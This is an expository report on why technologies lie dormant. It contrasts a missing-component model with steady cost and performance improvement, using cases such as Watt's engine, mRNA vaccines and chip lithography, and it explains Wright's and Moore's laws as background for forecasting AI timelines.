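# Missing Components and Steady Improvement: Two Models of Why Technologies Lie Dormant, and What They Imply for AI Timelines

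## What it means for a technology to lie dormant, and two explanations

In the history of technology, dormancy is the period, often decades long, between a technology's first conception or demonstration and its wide practical use. The engineer Trevithick had a working steam carriage around 1803 but found nobody to finance it, and automobiles were not made in large numbers until more than a century later. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but researchers neglected it for over a decade because they thought it too hard to produce in quantity. Howard Florey's laboratory took it up in the early 1940s. Jason Crawford (2019), who writes on the history of industrial progress, collected these cases and several like them. Dormancy now matters for artificial intelligence because forecasts of when machines will do most human cognitive work depend partly on whether something essential is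 still missing or whether present trends need only continue.

Related ideas are called "sleeping beauties". STIAS's *Sleeping Beauties* (2021), a summary of a lecture by the biologist Andreas Wagner, uses the term for innovations in nature and culture that fail at first and succeed only after a long wait. Van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) uses it for scientific papers that go unnoticed for years and then suddenly attract attention. A technology can lie dormant without going unnoticed. People talked about flying machines for centuries before anyone flew one.

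### Dormancy and slow diffusion

Delays that come after a technology is ready need to be set aside. Diffusion is economists' term for the process by which people and firms take up a new technology, and Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, reserves "innovation" for a product's first public use. After that first use, a product may work and pay for itself but still spread slowly. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, give one reason, which is that buyers can choose to adopt later. The costs of installation and learning come up front and can't be recovered, while the benefits arrive over years, so an uncertain buyer does well to wait until the benefits are somewhat above the costs. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, describe two other reasons. In "epidemic" models, firms pass up profitable technologies because they haven't heard of them, and they can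 learn of them only from those who have already adopted. In "probit" models, firms differ in what adoption would cost or earn them, so they adopt at different times.

Scurvy is a clear case of slow diffusion rather than dormancy. In 1747, a crude controlled experiment showed that lime juice prevents and cures the disease, but the British navy took more than forty years to make its use policy. The navy did not need a further discovery or a lower price to adopt it. Crawford suggests that the navy might have believed the result sooner if accepted standards for running and publishing experiments had existed.

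The line between dormancy and diffusion is less clear when a price is still falling. In one of Hall and Khan's models, each person adopts a product once it costs less than it is worth to them, so a few enthusiasts may buy long before everyone else. A workable convention is to end dormancy when the product works and is worth its price to a large class of ordinary buyers, and to count any later wait as diffusion. The distinction applies to AI as well. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, separates new AI methods from the products that firms build on them and from the adoption of those products, and points to a big gap between models and products. Forecasting when a capable model will exist is therefore separate from forecasting when it will be widely used.

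### Two explanations

People might simply have overlooked an invention that was within their reach, but this seems to happen less often than one would expect. The writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have been made earlier. For most the answer was no, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), which gives the aeroplane as an example. An engine with enough power for its weight appeared around 1880, so the earliest feasible date for powered flight was the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. By contrast, the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete appeared very long after they became feasible. These are an AI system's judgements about events that never happened, and a historian could dispute many of them. If the overall pattern is right, though, most of a long wait falls before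 the technology is feasible, so the question is what makes it infeasible.

Another of Crawford's essays for The Roots of Progress, *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, describes two conditions an invention must meet. It must be technically possible, which depends on scientific foundations, components, materials and manufacturing techniques. It must also have a market, meaning that someone can supply it at a price someone will pay. The two models that follow correspond roughly to these conditions.

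Under the missing-component model, a technology lies dormant until somebody makes a discrete discovery that supplies an enabling component. This is a part, material, process or idea without which the technology does not work at all. For example, researchers may fail for decades to make a vaccine because nobody knows which form of a viral protein the immune system must learn to recognise. Once a laboratory finds that form and a way to keep the protein in it, a working vaccine can follow within years.

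In the curve model, dormancy ends when steadily improving cost or performance crosses a threshold. Solar cells generated electricity for decades but were too expensive for ordinary power supply. Their price kept falling, and demand grew as they became cheaper than one rival source after another.

A threshold is the level of cost or performance at which a technology becomes worth using for a given purpose. A learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. For solar panels it is about 20%, according to Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%*. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to roughly a tenth of the original. A step is an abrupt improvement well outside the earlier trend. Steps fit most naturally with the missing-component model, since a new component can improve performance suddenly, but steady improvement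 can also produce changes that look sudden. For example, sales may jump in the year the price passes the threshold, even if the price fell by its usual amount.

### The budget test

To decide which model fits a particular case, it helps to ask whether a buyer with unlimited money could have had a working version made with the components of the day. If so, the obstacle was cost and the curve model fits. If not, something was missing. This budget test was devised for this report and is not an established method in the study of innovation.

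Nathan Rothschild was probably the richest man in the world when he died in 1836 of an infection that doctors now cure routinely, and President Coolidge's son died in 1924 after a blister on his toe became infected. Reason Foundation's *Nothing to sneeze at* recounts both deaths. Both families had money, but penicillin was not yet available. When economists measure the cost of living, they can treat a good that has not yet come to market as if it had a price just high enough to bring demand to zero, which Hausman's *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* calls a "virtual" price. This is a sensible way to value a new good after it arrives, but it treats a drug that nobody can make like a drug that nobody can afford, and a forecaster needs to distinguish the two.

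Suppose a company has a machine that turns seawater into drinking water at fifty dollars a litre. A millionaire could drink from it every day, and only its price keeps it from a mass market. By contrast, no amount of money would produce a pill for a disease whose cause nobody understands, because no chemist would know what to put in it.

A household robot that folds one shirt an hour and tears every third one is harder to classify. A rich buyer could have one but would not want it. If ten times the money would buy better motors and a gentler grip, the obstacle is cost again. But perhaps the best robot at any price still tears shirts. Then no budget would buy a useful robot, yet there may be no discovery to wait for, because its speed and grip may be improving by a tenth each year, on course to become useful without any event that a historian could date. The budget test is good at identifying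 cost obstacles but poor at distinguishing a missing discovery from gradual improvement. For a crude device that already works, one also has to ask whether some measurable quantity is moving steadily towards the threshold of usefulness. Such devices are common in the historical record. The Roots of Progress mentions computing machines that were too slow, threshing machines that broke down too often and light bulbs that burned out too quickly.

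The imagined buyer with "unlimited money" may purchase any quantity of existing parts, materials and skilled labour, but not discoveries, or else every physically possible technology would pass. This rule leaves some cases open. Penicillin existed in the 1930s, and even in the early 1940s Florey's group was badly short of funds. A generous patron might have paid for enough of the drug to treat a few patients, but it is debatable whether that patron would have been buying production or paying chemists to invent a process.

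The budget test also runs into difficulty when it allows sums that no economy could raise. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates the cost of training a current AI model on older hardware. Training on ENIAC, the electronic computer that the United States Army acquired in 1946, would cost about $9 billion trillion in today's money, some 70 million times the world economy's present output. Under the article's assumptions about ENIAC's speed and nine-year life, it would take roughly 700 trillion of the machines. Training would cost $12 billion on the leading supercomputer of 2012 and $105 million on 2026 hardware. Read literally, the budget test would give "yes" for 1946, which is absurd. A better test would cap the budget at what a large government could spend, so that the answer changes from no to yes somewhere between 1946 and 2012 as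 computing gets cheaper. The estimate explicitly excludes algorithms and training data, so it prices only the computing and assumes that the other components were available.

### Why the answer depends on the description

An engineer who wants to build an electric airliner might say that the battery is missing. Batteries exist, but they are too heavy. If the component is defined as "a battery", it is present and improving, and the case fits the curve model. If it is defined as "a battery that stores several times as much energy per kilogram", it is not available at any price, and the case looks like a missing component.

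The aeroplane's history can be read in the same two ways. The Roots of Progress names the internal combustion engine as the component that flight required, and an engine is something people either have or lack. Marginal Revolution cites a high power-to-weight ratio, which can improve gradually. Even The Roots of Progress lists "cheap steel girders" as a technical precondition for skyscrapers, and the cost of steel can fall gradually too. Both readings are possible partly because components have components of their own. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a historical map of over 1,550 technologies, each descended from earlier versions, prerequisites or parts that people combined. A component that seems to arrive suddenly may therefore result from slow improvement in the technologies it depends on.

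Loose descriptions can also make a technology seem available when it was not. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven spinning device in antiquity, and some readers conclude that the Romans had steam engines. *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, also from The Roots of Progress, cites an analysis in which James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque than Hero's device. The same essay corrects its author's earlier description of an early bicycle as made of wood and iron, both ancient materials. A correspondent had pointed out that the bicycle reportedly ran on brass ball bearings, which were much newer.

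A technology's purpose matters as much as its description in deciding whether it is dormant, because the purpose sets the threshold it must meet. In the 1960s, solar panels were dormant as a source of household electricity because they were far too expensive. But University College Cork's *Why has the cost of renewable energy fallen so much* notes that satellites and offshore oil rigs used them in that decade, since performance there mattered more than price.

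Early computers show that the result of the budget test can depend on what the technology is for. The Roots of Progress estimates that ENIAC multiplied over 2,000 times faster than the Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical machine that was probably not much faster than a person with a desk calculator. An army that needed many separate firing tables could have matched ENIAC's output by buying more Mark Is or hiring more people, but without electronic parts, no amount of money could have sped up one long chain of calculations in which each depended on the last.

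So the budget test gives a stable answer only if the person applying it first specifies the purpose, the required performance and the date. Even then, the answer is a judgement about what was feasible, and two careful people may disagree about the same technology.

### What each model gives a forecaster to watch

Where the curve model applies, researchers can use past costs to forecast future ones, with confidence intervals, as What's New Under the Sun, a newsletter on innovation research, describes. They still have to know where the threshold lies and trust that the trend will hold, but each new year's price is evidence about when the technology will arrive.

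A technology with a missing component may offer no comparable trend, because a product that nobody can make has no sales or cumulative production from which to measure a learning rate. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks puts the time from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration at ten to twenty years, and adds that some ideas take much longer because one hard step takes decades to solve. To an outsider, the field can look much the same one year before that step is solved as it did twenty years before, which is why the two models spread probability over future dates so differently. However, forecasters often get some notice after the discovery. The Roots of Progress considers a gap of a decade or more between a key enabling technology and a commercial product unsurprising, and allows two or three decades when the enabler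 is a scientific discovery.

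## How a missing component blocks a technology

James Watt's steam engine, patented in 1769, is a simple case of the missing-component model. Unlike the older Newcomen engine, it needed a piston that fitted closely inside its cylinder, and no workshop could bore a large cylinder accurately enough. For his first engine, Watt used a tin cylinder hammered to shape against a block of hard wood and packed the gaps with felt, paper and oiled rags. Then the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a boring mill that could cut cylinders accurately enough, and commercial engines were running by 1776. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) dates the engine's commercial practicability from the use of that mill.

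### Why improving the other parts does not help

One rough way to model the effect of a missing component is to grade each essential part of a device from 0 (absent) to 1 (as good as anyone could want) and multiply the grades. A device with four parts graded 0.5 and a fifth part absent has a usefulness of 0. If engineers spend twenty years raising the four parts to 0.9, its usefulness is still 0, and anyone who measures only the finished device sees no progress. Adding the fifth part, also at 0.9, then raises usefulness to about 0.59. Adding that same part at the start would have raised it to only about 0.06, so most of the jump comes from the earlier improvements to the other four parts.

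The arithmetic assumes that people had a reason to keep improving the four parts during the wait. Usually they do, because the parts have other uses. Red light-emitting diodes (LEDs) were on sale for decades before Isamu Akasaki, Hiroshi Amano and Shuji Nakamura learned to grow and treat gallium nitride well enough to make a bright blue one in the early 1990s, which made white LED lamps possible. Lasers that could carry signals existed from 1960, but glass fibre absorbed too much of their light until Corning made a far purer fibre in 1970.

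When a technology's other parts have no other use, nobody perfects them before the missing component arrives, and the new component exposes their weaknesses. Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited high-speed steel cutting tools in Paris in 1900. The tools made heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22. Rosenberg reports that ordinary lathes could not stand the strain, and that manufacturers spent much of the following decade redesigning the lathes' frames, gears and controls.

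### Messenger-RNA vaccines, 1990 to 2020

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions cells use to make a protein. An mRNA vaccine delivers the instructions for a viral protein, the recipient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. In 1990 Jon Wolff's group at the University of Wisconsin injected mRNA for a light-producing enzyme into the muscles of mice, and the muscles made the enzyme. In 1993 a French team wrapped mRNA for an influenza protein in liposomes, small bubbles of fat, and provoked an immune response in mice. Every stage of the process had worked in mice by 1993, 27 years before any regulator authorised an mRNA vaccine.

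One obstacle was the body's reaction to the RNA itself. Cells carry sensors called Toll-like receptors that detect genetic material from pathogens. When synthetic mRNA sets them off, according to the review *The Pivotal Role of Chemical Modifications in mRNA Therapeutics*, cells release interferons and other inflammatory signals, which raise the level of enzymes that destroy RNA. Treated cells also die, and another review, *mRNA-based therapies*, reports that this severely limited how much protein the mRNA could yield. A larger dose made the inflammation worse.

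Katalin Karikó, a biochemist, and Drew Weissman, an immunologist, worked on this at the University of Pennsylvania. They exposed human dendritic cells, which alert the immune system to infection, to RNA from different sources. Bacterial and mitochondrial RNA activated the cells, but mammalian transfer RNA, which contains many chemically altered nucleosides (the building blocks of RNA), did not. In 2005 Karikó and Weissman reported that synthetic RNA made with altered nucleosides, such as pseudouridine in place of uridine, largely escaped detection. *Harnessing mRNA technology for ischemic heart disease* adds that earlier work had shown a similar effect in DNA, and that pseudouridine was later found to increase protein output as well. Researchers have since mostly adopted a close relative, N1-methylpseudouridine, which is in both of the mRNA vaccines authorised in 2020.

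The other obstacle was delivery. RNA is large, fragile and negatively charged, so it rarely gets into a cell unaided. Lipid nanoparticles solve this with a fat that is neutral in the bloodstream. When a cell takes in the particle, it first encloses it in an acidic compartment, where the fat becomes positively charged and helps the RNA escape. Companies developed these particles mainly for a different kind of drug, short RNAs that silence genes. Between about 2005 and 2012, chemists screened one lipid after another and cut the dose needed to silence a liver gene in mice by more than a hundredfold. The first gene-silencing drug of this type won approval in the United States in 2018. By then Moderna had already tested influenza vaccines that combined altered nucleosides with lipid nanoparticles, in a human trial that began at the end of 2015.

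Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March. The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in a trial with about 43,000 participants, and Moderna's prevented about 94% in a trial with about 30,000. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, and the United States followed nine days later.

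Only some of the components of an mRNA vaccine were missing in 1990. Laboratories could already make mRNA in a test tube. Delivery was poor but improved measurably over time, much as the steady-improvement model predicts. A way to hide RNA from the immune system was missing, and more funding could not have supplied one, because immunologists identified the receptors that detect RNA only between 2001 and 2004. Both 2020 mRNA vaccines also used a version of the virus's spike protein that two small changes lock into its original shape, a technique from work on a related virus published in 2017. This was helpful but not essential, because AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used a different delivery method, worked with an unaltered spike.

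Even the altered nucleosides may not have been necessary. The German company CureVac tested a vaccine with lipid nanoparticles and ordinary nucleosides, and in 2021 reported 48% efficacy. It used 12 micrograms of RNA per dose, compared with 30 for Pfizer–BioNTech and 100 for Moderna, and many researchers suspected that unaltered RNA was too inflammatory to give in larger amounts. New variants of the virus had also spread by then, so the efficacy figures are not directly comparable. The result suggests that without Karikó and Weissman's discovery the vaccine would have been worse, but perhaps usable after further work.

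The case also fits poorly with the claim that a technology becomes usable soon after its missing component arrives. Authorisation came fifteen years after the 2005 paper, and work on delivery took up roughly the first ten. Both parts were then available, but no company had a vaccine that governments urgently wanted. The pandemic supplied the money, the volunteers and enough infections to give a result within months. The missing-component model explains why the 1990 experiments led nowhere for so long, but it explains much less well why authorisation came in 2020.

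### What sets the length of the wait

Effort matters, and people do not spread it evenly over problems. Rosenberg argues that a visible mismatch between parts can explain why firms look for a particular improvement at a particular time, whereas the wish to cut costs cannot, because firms always have it. He calls the resulting chains of improvements "compulsive sequences". An improvement in one part cannot bring its benefit until another part catches up, so engineers turn to the slower part. In eighteenth-century England, Kay's flying shuttle sped up weaving until spinners could not keep pace. Inventors then mechanised spinning, which left too few weavers, and the power loom followed. The response could be quick. Henry Bessemer concluded from a trial in December 1854 that cast iron was too weak for his new gun, and his first patent for a better metal is dated less than three weeks later.

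Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, uses the military term "reverse salient" for a part that has fallen behind an advancing system, like a section of a front line that lags behind the rest. His example is the ship's compass. Magnetic compasses worked well on wooden sailing ships, but iron hulls and electric motors disturbed them, and the errors became more serious as the range of guns increased. Elmer Sperry and other inventors knew exactly what the navies needed, and an arms race provided funds. By the eve of the First World War, several of them had introduced a gyrocompass, which finds north from the rotation of the earth.

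A reverse salient is closer to a bottleneck, a component whose slow improvement limits the improvement of the whole, than to a missing component. The magnetic compass, for example, was available, but other improvements had made it inadequate. Still, Hughes and Rosenberg describe engineers who can specify the part they lack, which probably shortens the wait. Watt knew how round his cylinder had to be. In the 1990s, mRNA researchers knew that their molecule caused inflammation but not which feature of it was responsible, so they could not specify what they needed. Few people were looking for the answer, either. Karikó repeatedly failed to win grants, and her university demoted her in 1995.

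Chance also played a part. Karikó and Weissman began to collaborate after they met at a photocopier in the late 1990s. The discovery would probably have come sooner if more people had been looking for it, but nobody could have said how much sooner.

Progress in another field may matter most. The mRNA vaccine depended on immunologists who studied infection and on chemists who wanted to silence genes. In a smaller case from the 1890s, bicycle makers had a new tool that shaped the outside of wheel hubs faster than their drills could bore the inside. They solved this by adopting an oil-cooled drill that gunmakers already used for barrels. A forecaster who followed only mRNA research or only bicycle making would have missed these advances.

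### Chipmaking tools without the right chemicals

The most systematic evidence on missing components comes from lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer covered in a light-sensitive coating called the resist. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) studied all ten generations of lithography machine that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. They interviewed 32 industry experts and measured how many years a generation took, from its first sale, to overtake the previously dominant one in market share. Customers knew that every new generation could print finer detail at launch than its predecessor.

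The smallest feature a machine can print is k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA depends on the lens, and k₁ depends largely on the mask and the resist. A machine with a shorter wavelength therefore prints finer lines, but only with a resist that reacts properly to that light. The lens and light source come with the machine, but the chipmaker has to add the mask and resist, which Adner and Kapoor call complements. To judge how ready the complements were for each generation, they counted articles about mask and resist problems in the main trade journal, and rated the challenge "high" where the count was above the average of 4.6. They also measured how much the old generation improved after the new one appeared.

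| Masks and resists for the new machine | Room to improve the old machine | New generations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Little | Proximity, projection, G-line, 193 nm immersion | Dominant after 3 years on average |
| Ready | Much | I-line | Dominant after 7 years |
| Not ready | Little | Electron-beam, X-ray | Never dominant |
| Not ready | Much | 248 nm, 193 nm, 157 nm | More than 11 years on average; 157 nm never took off |

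All five generations with ready complements took over the market, but only two of the five without them did. The 248 nm machines are the clearest example. Manufacturers first sold them in 1988, and they took eleven years to become dominant. Conference papers on suitable resists peaked in 1994, and sales took off as the number of papers fell, which suggests that chemists had by then solved the main problems. Here too it is hard to say whether the component was absent or just poor, because IBM chemists had devised the right kind of resist in the early 1980s, but it took years to develop a version that factories could rely on. Meanwhile, better masks let the older I-line machines print features of 350 nanometres, down from 500, so the new machines had to outperform a technology that was still improving.

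Ten cases from one industry are too few to estimate how long such delays usually last, and electron-beam machines were also slow, which would have hurt them even with a perfect resist. Adner and Kapoor expected a long delay and then a rapid takeover once the complements were ready in cases where the old machine had little room to improve. Electron-beam and X-ray machines never took over, because the G-line generation arrived first and worked with existing masks and resists. A technology that is missing a component can therefore lose its place to a rival that already has everything it needs, and then lie dormant indefinitely.

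### Signatures of a missing component

If the model is right, the performance of the whole device should stay flat, or at zero, while its parts improve, and then jump. A similar pattern is common in data on products already on sale. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) assembled 804 technology-years of performance data for 25 technologies in six markets. They fitted a "Step And Wait" model, in which performance stays flat for an irregular interval and then rises by an irregular amount. It predicted later performance better than traditional smooth curves did. The general form of Moore's law, in which performance improves by a fixed percentage each year, did not hold for all technologies even within a single market.

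But a jump does not prove that a component was missing. Sood and colleagues note that firms may hold products back to get the most from what they spend on launches. A product held back for three years would show flat performance and then a jump, even if the laboratory version improved every month. The evidence for a missing component is stronger when an identifiable part arrives at the same time as the jump.

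The missing-component model also predicts that several teams will succeed at nearly the same time, since a new component is often available to everyone who was waiting for it. The gyrocompass fits this pattern, as do the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines, which American regulators authorised a week apart. But the curve model predicts clusters too, because a falling price crosses the threshold for every firm at once. The vaccines' timing may also be because both makers started from a genome published on the same day. Only the missing-component model predicts that the successful teams all relied on a part that none of them could have had a few years earlier.

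The budget test also implies that extra money changes little before the missing component is available, unless it pays for the search for that component. This sign is harder to observe than the others because sponsors rarely keep paying for decades without results.

### The objection from hindsight

A historian who knows how a story ended can always pick out one part and call it the missing one. The boring mill arrived at about the same time as Watt's partnership with Matthew Boulton, who had capital and skilled workmen, and Parliament's extension of Watt's patent to 1800. A financier might call Boulton the missing component. Writers on mRNA vaccines likewise disagree about whether altered nucleosides, lipid nanoparticles or pandemic spending mattered most. Rosenberg himself warns that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing".

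There are two ways to reply. The first is to look for what engineers wrote before the outcome was known. Watt was searching for an accurate cylinder years before he had one, and chipmakers were publishing papers on the 248 nm resist problem from 1984, four years before the first machine went on sale. The second is to remove the part from the finished technology and see whether it still works, as CureVac more or less did. Each has a weakness. Engineers also correctly named resists as the obstacle for electron-beam and X-ray machines, but the industry bypassed that obstacle. Removal experiments are rare and seldom change only one thing.

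The objection still counts against neat histories, but it matters less to a forecaster, who has to name the missing part before it arrives. Lithography suggests that even forecasters who identify the part correctly may misjudge when it will be ready. Companies and governments spent hundreds of millions of dollars on new generations of the technology, and Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that industry roadmaps put each one three to five years from mainstream use. More often than not they took twice as long, and many never reached mainstream use.

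## How steady improvement carries a technology to a threshold

To predict when a technology will reach a threshold, a forecaster who uses the curve model needs a rule for projecting future costs from past ones. In Wright's law, cost depends on the number of units made so far, while in the general form of Moore's law it depends on the date. The two laws usually give similar forecasts, but their forecasts differ when production stalls.

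### Wright's aeroplanes

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of building successive aeroplanes. The cost fell steeply at first and then more and more slowly, but on logarithmic scales the curve looked like a straight line, which means that each doubling of the number built cut the cost by the same percentage. Wright had data on few aeroplanes. Mishina reports in *Learning by New Experiences* that one of Wright's series ended before the 150th aeroplane and another before the 40th.

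Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, finds the idea in military procurement at least a decade before Wright, and adds that Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve. Wright thought costs fell because workers became more proficient and had fewer changes to cope with, the firm spread setup time over more aeroplanes, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. Mishina points out that Adam Smith had explained the productivity of a pin factory in almost the same terms, but Smith credited the scale of production, not accumulated experience. Most data can't separate the two, because a growing factory's yearly and cumulative output rise together.

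The records for the B-17 bomber are fuller. Boeing's Seattle plant used an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour on each of the five it delivered in September 1941, and 15,316 on each of those it delivered in August 1944. Mishina's simplest fit to the monthly figures gives a fall of 27.9% for each doubling of cumulative output. That fit doesn't capture a later rise in hours, which reached 21,357 per aeroplane by December 1944 as the plant cut back, even though the cumulative total was still growing. Labour was only part of the cost. The government paid $242,200 for the first B-17 of the mass-produced version and $144,824 for the last, a fall of 40%, compared with almost 90% for labour hours at their lowest.

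### From the formula to a date

In its modern form, Wright's law is

c(x) = c₀ · x^(−α)

Here c₀ is the unit cost at the start, x is cumulative production as a multiple of the starting amount, and α sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−α). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to an α of 0.32, or roughly a third, which is why RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* gives the aircraft industry's rule of thumb two names, the "eighty per cent curve" and the "minus one-third curve".

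According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the aeroplanes built so far, not the cost of the latest one. Over a long production run, both measures give the same learning rate, because the average settles at a fixed multiple of the latest aeroplane's cost (about 1.5 at a learning rate of 20%).

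Suppose a product becomes worth buying for some purpose when its price falls to a tenth of today's. At a 20% learning rate, cumulative production must double about 10.3 times, since 0.8 to the power of 10.3 is about 0.1. It must therefore reach about 1,280 times its starting amount. If 1,000 units exist today, manufacturers must make well over a million more and sell nearly all of them at prices above the threshold. Satellite builders were early buyers of solar cells at such prices.

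The law gives no date until somebody also assumes how fast production will grow. If cumulative production grows 25% a year, it doubles about every 3.1 years and the threshold is about 32 years away. At 40% a year it is about 21 years away. The learning rate matters even more:

| Learning rate | Doublings needed for a tenfold fall | Cumulative production needed (start = 1) | Years at 25% growth | Years at 40% growth |
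|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.9 | 3.8 million | 68 | 45 |
| 20% | 10.3 | 1,280 | 32 | 21 |
| 30% | 6.5 | 88 | 20 | 13 |

Few markets could absorb 3.8 million times the starting amount, so a product with a learning rate of 10% may run out of customers long before it becomes ten times cheaper.

### Moore's law and Sahal's identity

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a microprocessor doubled about every two years. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* contrasts this with Wright's law, in which the passing of time does nothing by itself. The general form of Moore's law, applied to cost, is

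c(t) = c₀ · e^(−mt)

where t is the time in years and m is the rate of decline. It suits a technology that improves because engineers keep thinking about it, whether or not the factories are busy. Mishina calls this "learning by thinking", as opposed to learning by doing.

In 1979 Sahal showed that Wright's law and Moore's law are equivalent when cumulative production grows exponentially. If production grows at rate g, then x = e^(gt), and Wright's law becomes c = c₀ · e^(−αgt), which is Moore's law with m = αg. In the worked example, a 20% learning rate and 25% annual growth in cumulative production make cost fall about 6.9% a year. An analyst could describe that decline with either law, depending on whether they plotted price against time or against cumulative production.

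Production does not have to grow perfectly smoothly for the laws to look alike. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) point out in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that cumulative production is a running total, so good and bad years largely average out. By their formula, when production grows about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production has only about a twentieth of the variance of the growth rate of annual production. Cumulative production therefore looks much like a steady exponential even in an industry with quite erratic sales.

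### When production stalls

Suppose the manufacturers in the example grow their cumulative production 25% a year for sixteen years. By then the price is 32% of its original level, which is halfway to the threshold on a logarithmic scale. If the factories then close, under Wright's law the price stays there until they reopen. Under Moore's law it keeps falling 6.9% a year and reaches the threshold sixteen years later.

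A milder stall is almost as bad under Wright's law. If the factories repeat the sixteenth year's output every year, cumulative production still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the remaining wait is about 175 years instead of sixteen.

Solar and wind power will soon provide a real but mild case of slowing growth. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at present growth rates the two would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Extending Moore's law gives solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, whereas Wright's law, combined with plausible scenarios for slower deployment, gives $12 to $15. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast. It could be much larger for a technology whose production stopped early,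 when it had few buyers.

### Testing the laws on 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's and Moore's laws with four alternatives. They collected 10 to 39 years of annual data on the unit cost (or price) and production of each of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer.

Their method, called hindcasting, was to pick a year, fit each law to the data available before it, and forecast the cost for every later year in the series. They compared these forecasts with the actual costs, then repeated the process from other starting years. They measured error as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs, so a forecast of twice the true cost counted as much as a forecast of half of it. This produced 37,745 errors.

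| Law | What cost depends on | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a one-year lag | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Much the same as Wright |
| Moore | The date | Close behind, slightly worse over long periods |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse over long periods |
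| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production | Fitted past data well but forecast badly |

The two laws with an extra variable did poorly over long periods or failed altogether, probably because a formula with more parameters can fit random fluctuations in a short series and project them forward. Goddard's law, which uses only economies of scale, did slightly worse than Wright's. Nagy and colleagues concluded that scale and learning both matter. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

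The square root of the forecast error began at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. A typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 ten years ahead and about 3 twenty years ahead. For a product whose cost falls 7% a year, a threefold error in cost moves the date of the threshold by about fifteen years, so even a good curve leaves a wide range of possible dates.

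The test could not settle which law was right, because production had grown roughly exponentially in nearly every case. Nagy and colleagues acknowledged that they would need examples where it had not. They measured α for each technology directly and also calculated it from Sahal's identity, as m divided by g, and the two values agreed closely. Lafond and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 51 technologies and gave Wright's law the advantage of using the true figures for later production, but it still did only slightly better.

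Other evidence is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved substantially with hardly any production, which favours Moore's law. But information technology has improved at an accelerating rate over long periods, so the constant annual percentage in Moore's law fits only short stretches. In 2026, Baumgärtner and Farmer still describe the choice as an open question. Solar cells and wartime factories offer some evidence on the further question of whether production causes costs to fall.

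### The technologies that left no data

Nagy and colleagues required ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, so their database could not include a product that its makers abandoned after four years or one that never left the laboratory. Lafond and colleagues drew mostly on curves that other researchers had published, and they acknowledge that these are not a representative sample. They also began with technologies that had shown a significant rate of improvement, and they dropped the electric cooker because its production had not grown.

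These choices are reasonable for comparing forecasting methods, but they bias estimates of how likely a new technology is to get cheaper at all. We can conclude from the data that costs are fairly predictable for products that kept selling and improving. A forecaster who gives a new invention a 20% learning rate because that is typical is assuming that it will also keep selling and improving.

It is easy to assume steady improvement even for a technology that is not yet on the market. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) adds Wright's law to a method for estimating the cost of fusion plants, including their magnets and lasers. Because fusion power is not yet sold, the learning rates have to come from judgement or from other industries. The method sensibly treats learning as a source of uncertainty in its probabilistic estimates.

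Sources disagree about how many technologies follow a learning curve. Our World in Data thinks most do not, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. Nagy and colleagues thought that all the technologies they studied behaved in roughly the same way and differed mainly in how fast they improved. Part of the disagreement may be over whether a 2% annual fall in cost counts as following a learning curve, since a decline that slow will rarely carry a product across a distant threshold.

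### Fast learners and slow learners

Learning rates vary widely even among the technologies that got into the data. The figures below come from the trends that Lafond and colleagues fitted, converted to percentages:

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Growth of cumulative production per year | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 44% |
| Memory chips | 36% | 89% | 38% |
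| Solar modules | 11% | 37% | 23% |
| Beer | 4% | 16% | 15% |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 10% | 13% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 5% |
| Milk | 2% | 1% | 83% |

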